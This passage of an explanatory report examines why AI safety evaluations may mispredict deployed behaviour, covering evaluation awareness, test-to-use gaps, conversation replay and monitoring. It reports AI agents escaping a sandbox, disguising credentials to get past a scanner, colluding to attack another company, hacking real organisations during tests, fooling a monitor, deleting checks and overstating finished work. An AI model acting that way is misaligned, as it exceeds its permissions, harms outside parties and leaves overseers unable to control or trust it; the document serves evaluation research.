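The middle row also applies if the evaluators think that 20% and 90% are equally likely. A clean result may therefore give them little reassurance even if they only suspect that the model recognises their tests. More tests of the same kind would not help much. With a 90% pass rate, five clean results would lower the probability only to about 8%, even if the tests were independent. They probably would not be, because a model that recognised one would probably recognise the others.

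The value of $q$ depends heavily on which tests the model recognises. A model might never misbehave in tests it recognises but misbehave in 10% of the others. If it recognises a random 80% of tests, each test has a 2% chance of exposing it, and it would get through 100 tests unexposed only 13% of the time. If it recognises 98%, it would get through 82% of the time. If it can tell from the subject matter that it is being tested whenever a test offers a real chance of sabotage, it would always pass, even if it failed to recognise most of the ordinary coding tasks.

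Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the problem as a difference between two rates. If $P_T$ is the rate of some behaviour in contexts that resemble tests and $P_D$ is the rate in contexts that resemble real use, the evaluation differential is

$$ED=P_T-P_D.$$

A model's average rate of misbehaviour across realistic and test-like contexts can't show whether it behaves differently in the two. If half the contexts are of each kind, a model that always misbehaves in realistic contexts and never in test-like ones has the same 50% average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both, but the first would misbehave twice as often in real use.

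How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on the claim. If a model writes working malware in a test, the test still proves that it can, even if the model knew it was being tested. Claims about how often a model schemes are less secure. If a model schemes 5% of the time in a test that suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, and a claim that it schemes less than 10% of the time in use would be false. These figures are illustrative. Correcting the measured rate requires an estimate of how much the test suppresses scheming, which evaluators usually lack.

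Developers can also increase $q$ unintentionally. Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research argue that developers should train on tests of misalignment only if they can show that most of the resulting improvement is real. They expect this to be difficult, because a model that had learned to recognise the tests would also score better. If they are right, a better score after such training is weak evidence of better alignment until the developer has ruled out this explanation.

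Anthropic's steering experiment is evidence that Sonnet 4.5's improvement did not come entirely from recognising tests. If it had, the model should have become worse than its predecessors when the researchers suppressed that recognition, and it didn't. The strength of this evidence depends on how complete the suppression was. If the model still recognised some tests, the experiment would overstate how well it behaves when it thinks a situation is real.

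Another reply is that developers don't rely on these tests alone. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also assesses Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 through monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, external testing and studies of the models' internals. Test recognition is less of a problem for some of these sources, especially internal use, where the work is real. External tests may have the same problem. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment assessment. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

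In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain because of incidents in which models misbehaved during hacking evaluations, which were separate from the alignment tests.

### More realistic tests

The most direct remedy is to build tests from real work. The company could take tasks that its programmers have already given the assistant and run them in a copy of its own software. It could also take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write another, a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025.

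Traces of the original model can remain in the rest of such a conversation. Even after Li and colleagues removed and regenerated up to nine messages, the identity of the original model still explained about 8 to 11% of the variation in judgments. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model under test, or from a family whose conversations models rate as similarly realistic. A company testing the next version of its assistant would usually have conversations from earlier versions.

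An accurate scenario can also fail if it contradicts what the model believes. Hobbhahn describes a test scenario that mentioned the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model didn't know that o4 existed and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so his team changed the scenario until the model found it plausible. Models are also often wrong about the date. Evaluators may therefore have to write scenarios that fit a model's false beliefs, and revise them for models with different ones.

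In the simulation that Souly and colleagues used, when the tested model voices suspicion, the model running the test can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. This produces more conversations in which the tested model voices no suspicion, but it could also select for those in which the model was suspicious and said nothing. The researchers expect this effect to be small for now, because the model running the test does not search very hard for conversations without voiced suspicion.

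They also argue that not every sign of recognition is a reason to worry. If a task would make a model equally suspicious in real use, its behaviour in the test may still be a fair guide. An assistant that suspects a trap whenever it sees a master password would presumably suspect one in the company's real system too. This argument is reasonable as long as real use gives the model no better clues about whether it is being tested. A model that works on the same system for months may eventually become sure that the work is real, and a short test can't reproduce that.

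### Changing the model's internals

Evaluators can instead leave the test unchanged and try to make the model treat it as real by steering it, which means altering its internal activity as it runs. Steering is attractive for dangerous scenarios, where the task itself reveals that it is a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by steering or removing internal patterns linked to test awareness. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have. O’Brien recommends giving independent evaluators this access under agreed security standards.

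It is hard to tell whether steering has worked. If the assistant stops mentioning tests, it may no longer recognise them, or it may still recognise them without saying so. Evaluators could check by asking it afterwards to tell tests from real sessions. If it still can, the suppression was incomplete. If it can't, they have better evidence that the suppression worked, though the steering may have damaged its ability to answer the question.

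A stronger check is to hide a known bad tendency in a copy of the model, as researchers did with password-locked models. Researchers could train the copy to sabotage code only when it classifies the work as real, then see whether steering brings out the sabotage in an obvious test. If it does, a clean result from the ordinary model under the same steering would be stronger evidence that the model is safe in this respect. But a model that came to recognise tests on its own might do so differently from the copy, and the check would not cover that.

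OpenAI warns that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, such as remarks about being tested, or for what detectors find in its internal activity, may teach it to avoid detection. While models still make such remarks, OpenAI is using them to check its other detection methods. Hobbhahn similarly worries that any of the proposed remedies could make a model's awareness of tests harder to see without reducing it.

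The company can rely less on propensity tests by testing its safeguards. O'Brien notes that evaluation awareness matters much less in control evaluations. If evaluators instruct the assistant to slip a flaw past the scanner, it matters little whether the assistant knows it is being tested, as long as it isn't sandbagging.

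## Differences between the system tested and the system in use

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, its test results can go out of date. An evaluation applies to a model with a particular set of tools, permissions, instructions and safeguards at one time. Suppose the software company tests its coding assistant in March on tasks that take about ten minutes. By September the assistant has internet access, works overnight, has had further training on the company's own code and hands jobs to other agents. The March results may have been correct for the system tested, but the company now uses a different one.

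### Tools and permissions

A new tool can make the conclusion about capability wrong, and a new permission can do the same for control if the safety argument relied on the assistant not having it. Both can also affect propensity by giving the assistant choices it never had in the tests.

Evaluators can also be wrong about what a model had access to during the test. In 2026 several developers disclosed that models under evaluation had reached the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the model was told that it had no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access, affecting three organisations. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

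An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August, which Irregular attributed to the same fault. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considers the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a single issue. Irregular told the four companies about it in late July, and they disclosed it separately.

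Misconfiguration doesn't explain every case. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model then took a series of unauthorised actions.

In July Anthropic wrote that its Claude models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September it withdrew the claim about belief as too strong, because that claim had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

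The new assessment draws on experiments in which researchers replayed parts of the incidents and changed what the model saw. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Stronger signs that it wasn't barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

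Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. When the researchers replayed the decision, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old barely changed this (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading data rather than changing it. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The same model with the same tools can therefore trespass often or not at all, depending on what it has been told about its permissions. A company that tests an assistant with clear limits in its instructions can't rely on the results if it later removes those limits.

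In these cases, models tended to behave worse when they said the situation was fake, although models that recognise a test may also behave better in it. When Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, and this time they were right. Their rates are therefore a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet. These rates are also probably higher than a fixed test would give, because Anthropic's automated auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour.

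Anthropic had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It had never run a test using a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no solution within the permitted area. It has since added such exercises and signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently.

### Scaffolds and longer tasks

A new scaffold can invalidate earlier findings about both capability and propensity. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found differences of up to about 20 points between test formats, which is a good reason to repeat the safety tests when a company moves its assistant from a chat window to an agent scaffold.

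Longer tasks can change the findings on capability, propensity and control. The long-running model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from internal use had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In one incident OpenAI described in July 2026, the company had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and submitted its results publicly.

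Earlier models had given up on the submission, and OpenAI says they generally stopped and returned to the user when they met this kind of restriction. The sandbox had looked secure partly because these models stopped trying, so its record was weak evidence of how well it would contain a more persistent model. Tests designed for models that stop also can't measure what a model will do after an hour of failed attempts.

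In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. When a scanner blocked it, the model disguised its credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and said openly that this was the purpose. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, so each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so a model could respect a limit in a ten-minute test and lose track of it in an overnight run.

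OpenAI built new tests from these failures and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. This suggests that the new tests predict behaviour in use better than the old ones, because progress on a test that measured the wrong thing would probably not carry over. But OpenAI gives no figures. It also improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows whole runs, so the safer behaviour may be only partly due to the tests.

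OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the misconduct they missed to be low in severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. The replays were imperfect copies of the original situations, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing again.

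### Fine-tuning and new users

Fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies while its measured capabilities stay the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) give an example in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. They took real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Then they asked the original and warm versions questions about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

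The paper's summary gives a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages are mostly lower and depend on what the user says:

| What the user's message contains | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |
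| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who repeated only these tests after the fine-tuning would have concluded that little had changed. The models probably still knew most of the answers but had become less willing to contradict the user, so findings about their propensities from before the fine-tuning no longer held.

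Fine-tuning in general did not cause the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a preprint of the study, reports that instructing two models to be warmer, without any fine-tuning, also raised their errors by up to 12 and 14 points when users stated false beliefs. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning, but any customer who can write a model's standing instructions could cause it.

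The table also shows that a change of users can overturn a finding about propensity. A company might test a warm model with plain exam questions and then offer it as a companion to lonely people, who are more likely to tell it that they are sad. The model would be the same, but the gap between its error rate and the original model's would be wider than the test suggested. New users can also change the finding about capability if they are more skilled than the trial participants.

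### Other agents and changing safeguards

The attack on Hugging Face involved a group of agents, whereas each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a model working alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the group's work would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

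The presence of other agents can therefore invalidate a finding about propensity, because an agent tested alone has no peers to help. It can also invalidate a finding about capability. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Information sharing partly explains this. Suppose each agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular weakness. A single agent will almost certainly miss it, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 finds it is about 70%, and that agent can then tell the rest. Isolation was itself one of the control safeguards, and it failed.

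Changes in safeguards mainly affect the assessment of control, and they can make a system safer or more dangerous than the one tested. Anthropic ran its hacking exercises without the safeguards on its released models, to measure what the models could do. It says the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which block dangerous hacking requests, would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. In that respect, ordinary users get a safer system than the evaluators had.

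A safeguard can also become less effective without anyone altering it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the records of the incidents, the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. The monitor, itself an AI model, had accepted Mythos 5's written claims that nothing around it was real. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer who had tested the monitor on Opus 4.7 would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on the newer model.

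### Internal use before testing is complete

OpenAI's staff were already using the long-running model when they discovered that their tests didn't suit it. This supports OpenAI's argument that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should therefore begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause it.

The drawback is that the first users take a risk nobody has yet measured. Inside a developer, a model may also be able to reach valuable code and other people's machines. Among the minor incidents in OpenAI's replays, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public submission to the contest, but other participants had already seen its method, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

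A developer deciding whether to begin internal use also lacks evidence that reviewers later rely on. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. No such record exists on the first day of internal use, so the developer has more reason to limit what the model can access. The developer should also monitor whole runs from the start, whereas OpenAI added this monitoring after the failures.

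Testing can be the riskiest early use of a model. Evaluators often test what a model can do with its usual safeguards switched off, and they may give it tasks that call for an attack. OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it restored internal access several weeks earlier. The next day it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which its agents had carried out during an evaluation. The two statements are compatible because the first concerned internal use, but the safeguards on internal use gave no assurance about evaluations. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system its models run in.

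### Which changes call for a new test

A developer could catch many problems by repeating its tests after every material change. Ibrahim and colleagues exposed the effect of warmth with 1,625 questions, which a developer could easily run again after each round of fine-tuning. The software company could likewise retest its assistant before giving it internet access.

However, the developer can't test every combination. Seven factors (tools, scaffold, task length, training, users, other agents and safeguards) with only two settings each give $2^7=128$ configurations. Some are also hard to reproduce. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) calls tool use the hardest case, because evaluators may have to rebuild outside systems that keep changing. The developer therefore has to decide which changes matter before it has the test results that would show this.

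Developers can state in advance which later models an assessment covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. METR (2026) describes a claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report, about the risk from automated research, as covering "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". Capability is a reasonable test of scope when the harm requires great skill, but it is less suitable for claims about tendencies. In Anthropic's simulated tests of whether models try to leave a sandbox, Sonnet 4.6, from a less capable line of models, tried in 70% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 56%. Some of that difference may be chance, but the result gives no reason to assume a weaker model is better behaved. A rule based on capability would also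 have treated most of the warm models as unchanged.

Tests don't always show whether a change matters. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included some early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, such as tasks where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. The second left them out and did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

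A more careful approach is to write down the conditions each safety conclusion depends on, and to test again if any of them changes. For the coding assistant, these might be that it has no internet access, that no task lasts longer than an hour, and that a person reviews every suspicious change. Letting it work overnight would then require a new test, because it breaks the one-hour limit, but changing its colour scheme would not. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of, and the company has to keep checking that they are true. One written condition of Anthropic's hacking exercises was that the model had no internet access, but for months neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that this was false.

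## Comparing test results with behaviour in use

A developer that repeats its tests after every change has up-to-date results, but still doesn't know how well they predict what the system does in use. To find out, it can compare how often a particular behaviour occurs in the tests and in comparable real use. The software company, for example, could compare how often its coding assistant alters the checks in the evaluators' tasks and in its programmers' tasks.

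### Matching the tasks and the scoring

The raw difference between the two rates can mislead. The assistant that cheated mainly on tasks that were too hard for it cheated on 15.5% of tasks in a test with many such tasks, but on about 2.5% in the company's work. The company would find a gap of about 13 points even though the assistant behaves the same way on the same kind of task in both places.

The evaluation differential avoids this problem by holding the task fixed. For each task $x$, Vishwarupe and colleagues subtract the rate in realistic surroundings, $P_D$, from the rate in test-like ones, $P_T$:

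$$ED_x=P_T(x)-P_D(x),$$

and the average over many tasks gives the overall figure. For the assistant above it is zero, because the two rates are equal for each kind of task. If the behaviour is harmful, a negative value means that the test makes the system look safer than it is.

The scoring has to match too, so that the same response to the same task gets the same score in either setting. This is difficult because evaluators know what to look for in a test they built. If the assistant cheats in 10% of tasks in both settings, but reviewers catch 90% of the cheating in the test and only 30% in the programmers' work, they will measure cheating rates of 9% and 3%. They would wrongly conclude that the assistant cheats more in tests.

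To compare gaps across different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues also divide the differential by the typical spread of the scores:

$$nED=\frac{P_T-P_D}{\sqrt{(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_D^2)/2}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_D^2$ are the variances of the scores in the two settings, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the result stable when the scores hardly vary. For a behaviour that either happens or doesn't, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its rate. Ignoring $\epsilon$, a rate of 1% in tests and 3% in use gives about −0.14, while 40% and 42% give about −0.04. In both cases there are two more incidents per hundred tasks in use than in tests, so a developer who wants to know how much harm to expect still needs the raw difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

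### What a gap does to a safety claim

How much of a claim survives a gap depends on what the claim says. The coding assistant might have cheated in 5% of its test tasks:

| Claim | What remains if behaviour differs between test and use |
|---|---|
| The assistant can cheat | All of it, because one case is enough |
| It cheats in 5% of tasks in use | No exact figure, but 5% is an upper or lower limit if the direction of the gap is known |
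| It cheats in fewer than 10% of tasks in use | Possibly nothing, if the test suppresses cheating |
| Any claim for which nobody can measure the gap | A weaker claim, until someone finds a way to measure it |

For a claim that the rate in use is at most some threshold $\tau$, the arithmetic is simple. Since $P_D=P_T-ED$, the claim is false whenever

$$ED<P_T-\tau.$$

With a test rate of 5% and a threshold of 10%, the claim fails if the test suppresses cheating by more than five points.

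Vishwarupe and colleagues apply these rules to OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against scheming, where covert misbehaviour rose after researchers removed the model's thoughts about being tested. They conclude that the training reduced scheming under test conditions, but that establishing a lasting reduction in use would also require running comparable tasks in realistic surroundings. They are equally cautious about the coding test in which Anthropic found internal signs that the model recognised the test in 16% of cases. Nobody had measured whether those signs were associated with different behaviour, so they would suspend any claim about how rarely the model acts destructively in use.

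These rules are strict. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some test tasks have no real counterpart, and these probably include many of the most important scenarios, such as an open opportunity to sabotage safety research. A developer who followed the rules would have to weaken most of its claims about catastrophic misbehaviour. The weaker claims may reflect the evidence accurately, but they would give the developer little basis for choosing between two models.

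### Replaying real conversations

A developer most needs to know the rate of unwanted behaviour in real use before release, when the new model has no users yet. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed estimating this rate by taking real conversations between users and the previous model and having the new model rewrite the last reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company now does this with recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing information that could identify the user. The rate of unwanted behaviour in the new replies is the forecast. After release, OpenAI measures the same behaviour in real conversations and checks how close the forecast was.

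OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts in advance for 20 kinds of behaviour, such as lying about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. It made the forecasts for earlier models after their release, so those forecasts are weaker evidence.

The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with this error would be 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. OpenAI also compared the method with two simpler ones: using its usual set of difficult prompts and assuming that the old model's rates would continue. It compared them on behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, since the old rate is already a good forecast for the others. The replays were substantially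 better than either alternative at predicting whether a behaviour would become more common and at estimating its rate.

They also exposed a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not been tracking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". It was the only new form of misalignment OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and the company says an automated search of the replays would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and OpenAI reached that conclusion in hindsight.

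Replayed conversations also give few clues that they are tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional benchmark tasks.

A forecast can be wrong because the replay is unrealistic or because users ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, OpenAI replayed a released model's conversations with the same model. The users and the model were the same, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay. Unrealistic replay explained much of the error, especially the largest errors. Better engineering can make replays more realistic, but it can't supply conversations that users have not had yet.

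Agents are harder to replay because what they do depends on files, websites and other tools that keep changing. OpenAI forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company from 120,000 sessions in which employees had used GPT-5.4 as an agent. Another model simulated the tools' responses. At first, the simulated sessions passed as real in only 11.6% of comparisons. After OpenAI gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. In December, however, OpenAI warned that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation, according to the news site Infobae.

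Like other limited tests, the replays can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to work for behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### What outsiders can measure

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's work because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried public ones instead. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. Then they compared the rates of 19 unwanted behaviours in these replies with OpenAI's figures for real use.

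Predictions from the old conversations were surprisingly accurate. Their average error was a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also appeared at close to its real rate. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours closely connected with agents' tasks, such as misrepresenting whether work is finished. An outsider with only public chats could therefore learn a fair amount about a chatbot but much less about a coding assistant.

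Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers by how often a judge found any problem in their replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to test for serious misconduct, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether models with more everyday faults also tend to be worse in serious situations, or whether everyday faults largely determine Petri's overall score. If the second explanation is right, the agreement provides little evidence about serious misconduct.

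Agents' real sessions are sometimes public too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. The judge found severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. It found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their work without permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's.

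Zhang used the same approach for both collections, so most of the difference probably comes from the users, the tasks or the models. A developer has no single rate "in real use" to compare its test result with. The software company needs its own logs, because its programmers may resemble neither group.

### Six models that did worse in the test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that models behaved worse in evaluations than in use, whereas most concern about evaluations is that models behave better when tested. The study looked at agents that run into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle during long tasks. It defined the gap as the difference between a model's performance in an evaluation and its performance on real decisions that test a comparable distinction.

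Infobae reports that the evaluation tested whether models respected warnings, and that the real decisions came from anonymised Codex records. All six models succeeded less often in the test than in the Codex records, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Because success meant good behaviour, the test made the models look more dangerous than they were in use.

The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of real cases. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. They succeeded in 46.1% of all test runs, in 61.3% of those where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those where they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file that a model will read. An unexpected warning can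 look like such an attack, so a model that ignored it may have been trying to act safely.

The percentages alone don't prove that the guesses caused the behaviour. A model that was already inclined to obey a warning might be more likely to conclude that the test was about warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment that varied what the models were told. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its success substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it. The experiment shows that a stated objective changes behaviour, but telling a model that a test measures respect for warnings is similar to telling it to respect them, so the result is weaker evidence about objectives that models guess for themselves.

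The gaps were largest in the models that most often voiced a wrong objective. This is better evidence for the explanation, though with six models it could be a coincidence. The test may also have been harder than real use. According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match the test to real cases only approximately. If the warnings in the test were easier to misread than those in Codex, the models would have done worse even without noticing they were being tested. Researchers could check this by placing warnings from real Codex sessions in the test environment.

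Other work also suggests that a model's behaviour depends on what it takes a test to be measuring. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's written reasoning about whether it was being tested. When the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. An evaluator who recorded only that the model had noticed a test would have missed this difference.

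Models can also behave better in tests than in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line hints at what the benchmark measures as well as announcing a test.

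If the gap can go in either direction, a developer can't correct a score from how often the model recognises tests alone. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The card reports that recognising a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit. cheema found little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A reader therefore can't tell whether to trust the model more or less than its audit score suggests.

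### Fixed tests, monitoring and auditing agents

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, each of which helps with a different part of the problem.

Fixed tests cover problems that OpenAI already knows about, such as agents that exceed their permissions or mislead users. Because every model faces the same tasks, developers can use the tests to compare models, notice when a new one gets worse and check whether a fix worked. But a comparison between two models can be wrong if their gaps between test and use differ as much as those Hsu and Arnesen found. A model that succeeded in 50% of test runs and did 37.4 points better in use would reach about 87%. One that succeeded in 60% and did 10.2 points better would reach about 70%, so the model with the higher test score would do worse in use.

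Monitoring covers training, internal use and replays of past conversations. It is the only one of OpenAI's methods that can estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use, and it works only if the behaviour is common enough to appear in the records and the monitors can recognise it. Training is further from customers' work than internal use is, because the developer chooses the tasks a model practises on.

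In adversarial auditing, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that were in the way and fabricating records without telling the user. A model also tried to leave its sandbox to recover lost data. As RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes, these results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and like the results of any search for failures, they don't show how often the failures occur.

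An audit can, however, give the monitors something specific to count. If an auditing agent finds that the coding assistant deletes a check after several failed attempts, the company can search its logs for similar deletions and estimate how often they happen. It can also build a fixed test of the same situation and run it on every new version. If a fix lowers the rate in the test but not in the logs, the assistant has probably learned something specific to the test.

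Outsiders may soon know more about how well this works at OpenAI. In November 2026 Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at the company and review its alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they will examine how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and will report to both OpenAI and the public.

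### Failures that became visible after release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users so much that the company withdrew it. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, blames training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. Records of real use don't help if the developer measures the wrong thing. Many people like flattery, so a higher share of thumbs-up ratings could have been a symptom of the problem. Running the new model on old conversations could have shown that it flattered people more, but only if someone had graded the replies for flattery.

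The study of more than 300,000 medical interactions that Bengio and colleagues cite shows that a strong benchmark result doesn't rule out unsafe advice, but it doesn't measure the difference between the rates of unsafe advice in testing and in use. If one response in 1,000 were unsafe, a benchmark of 1,000 questions would produce about one unsafe response, and 300,000 interactions would produce about 300. Hundreds of patients could therefore get bad advice even if the benchmark were perfectly accurate. To measure a difference in rates, researchers would have to grade the benchmark answers and the real responses by the same standard.

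### Harm that nobody counts

Every rate in use is a rate of detected behaviour. If $p$ is the true rate, $s$ the share of real cases that a monitor catches and $f$ the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake, the rate it reports is

$$m=sp+f(1-p).$$

If the coding assistant fabricates a result in one task out of 10,000, and the monitor catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000, it will flag about 11 tasks in every 10,000, and about ten of those will be false alarms. The company can remove the false alarms by having someone read each flagged task, but this won't reveal the fabrications the monitor missed, because nobody reads the unflagged tasks. The company can plant known fabrications in the records and see how many the monitor catches, although the assistant's own fabrications may be harder to spot.

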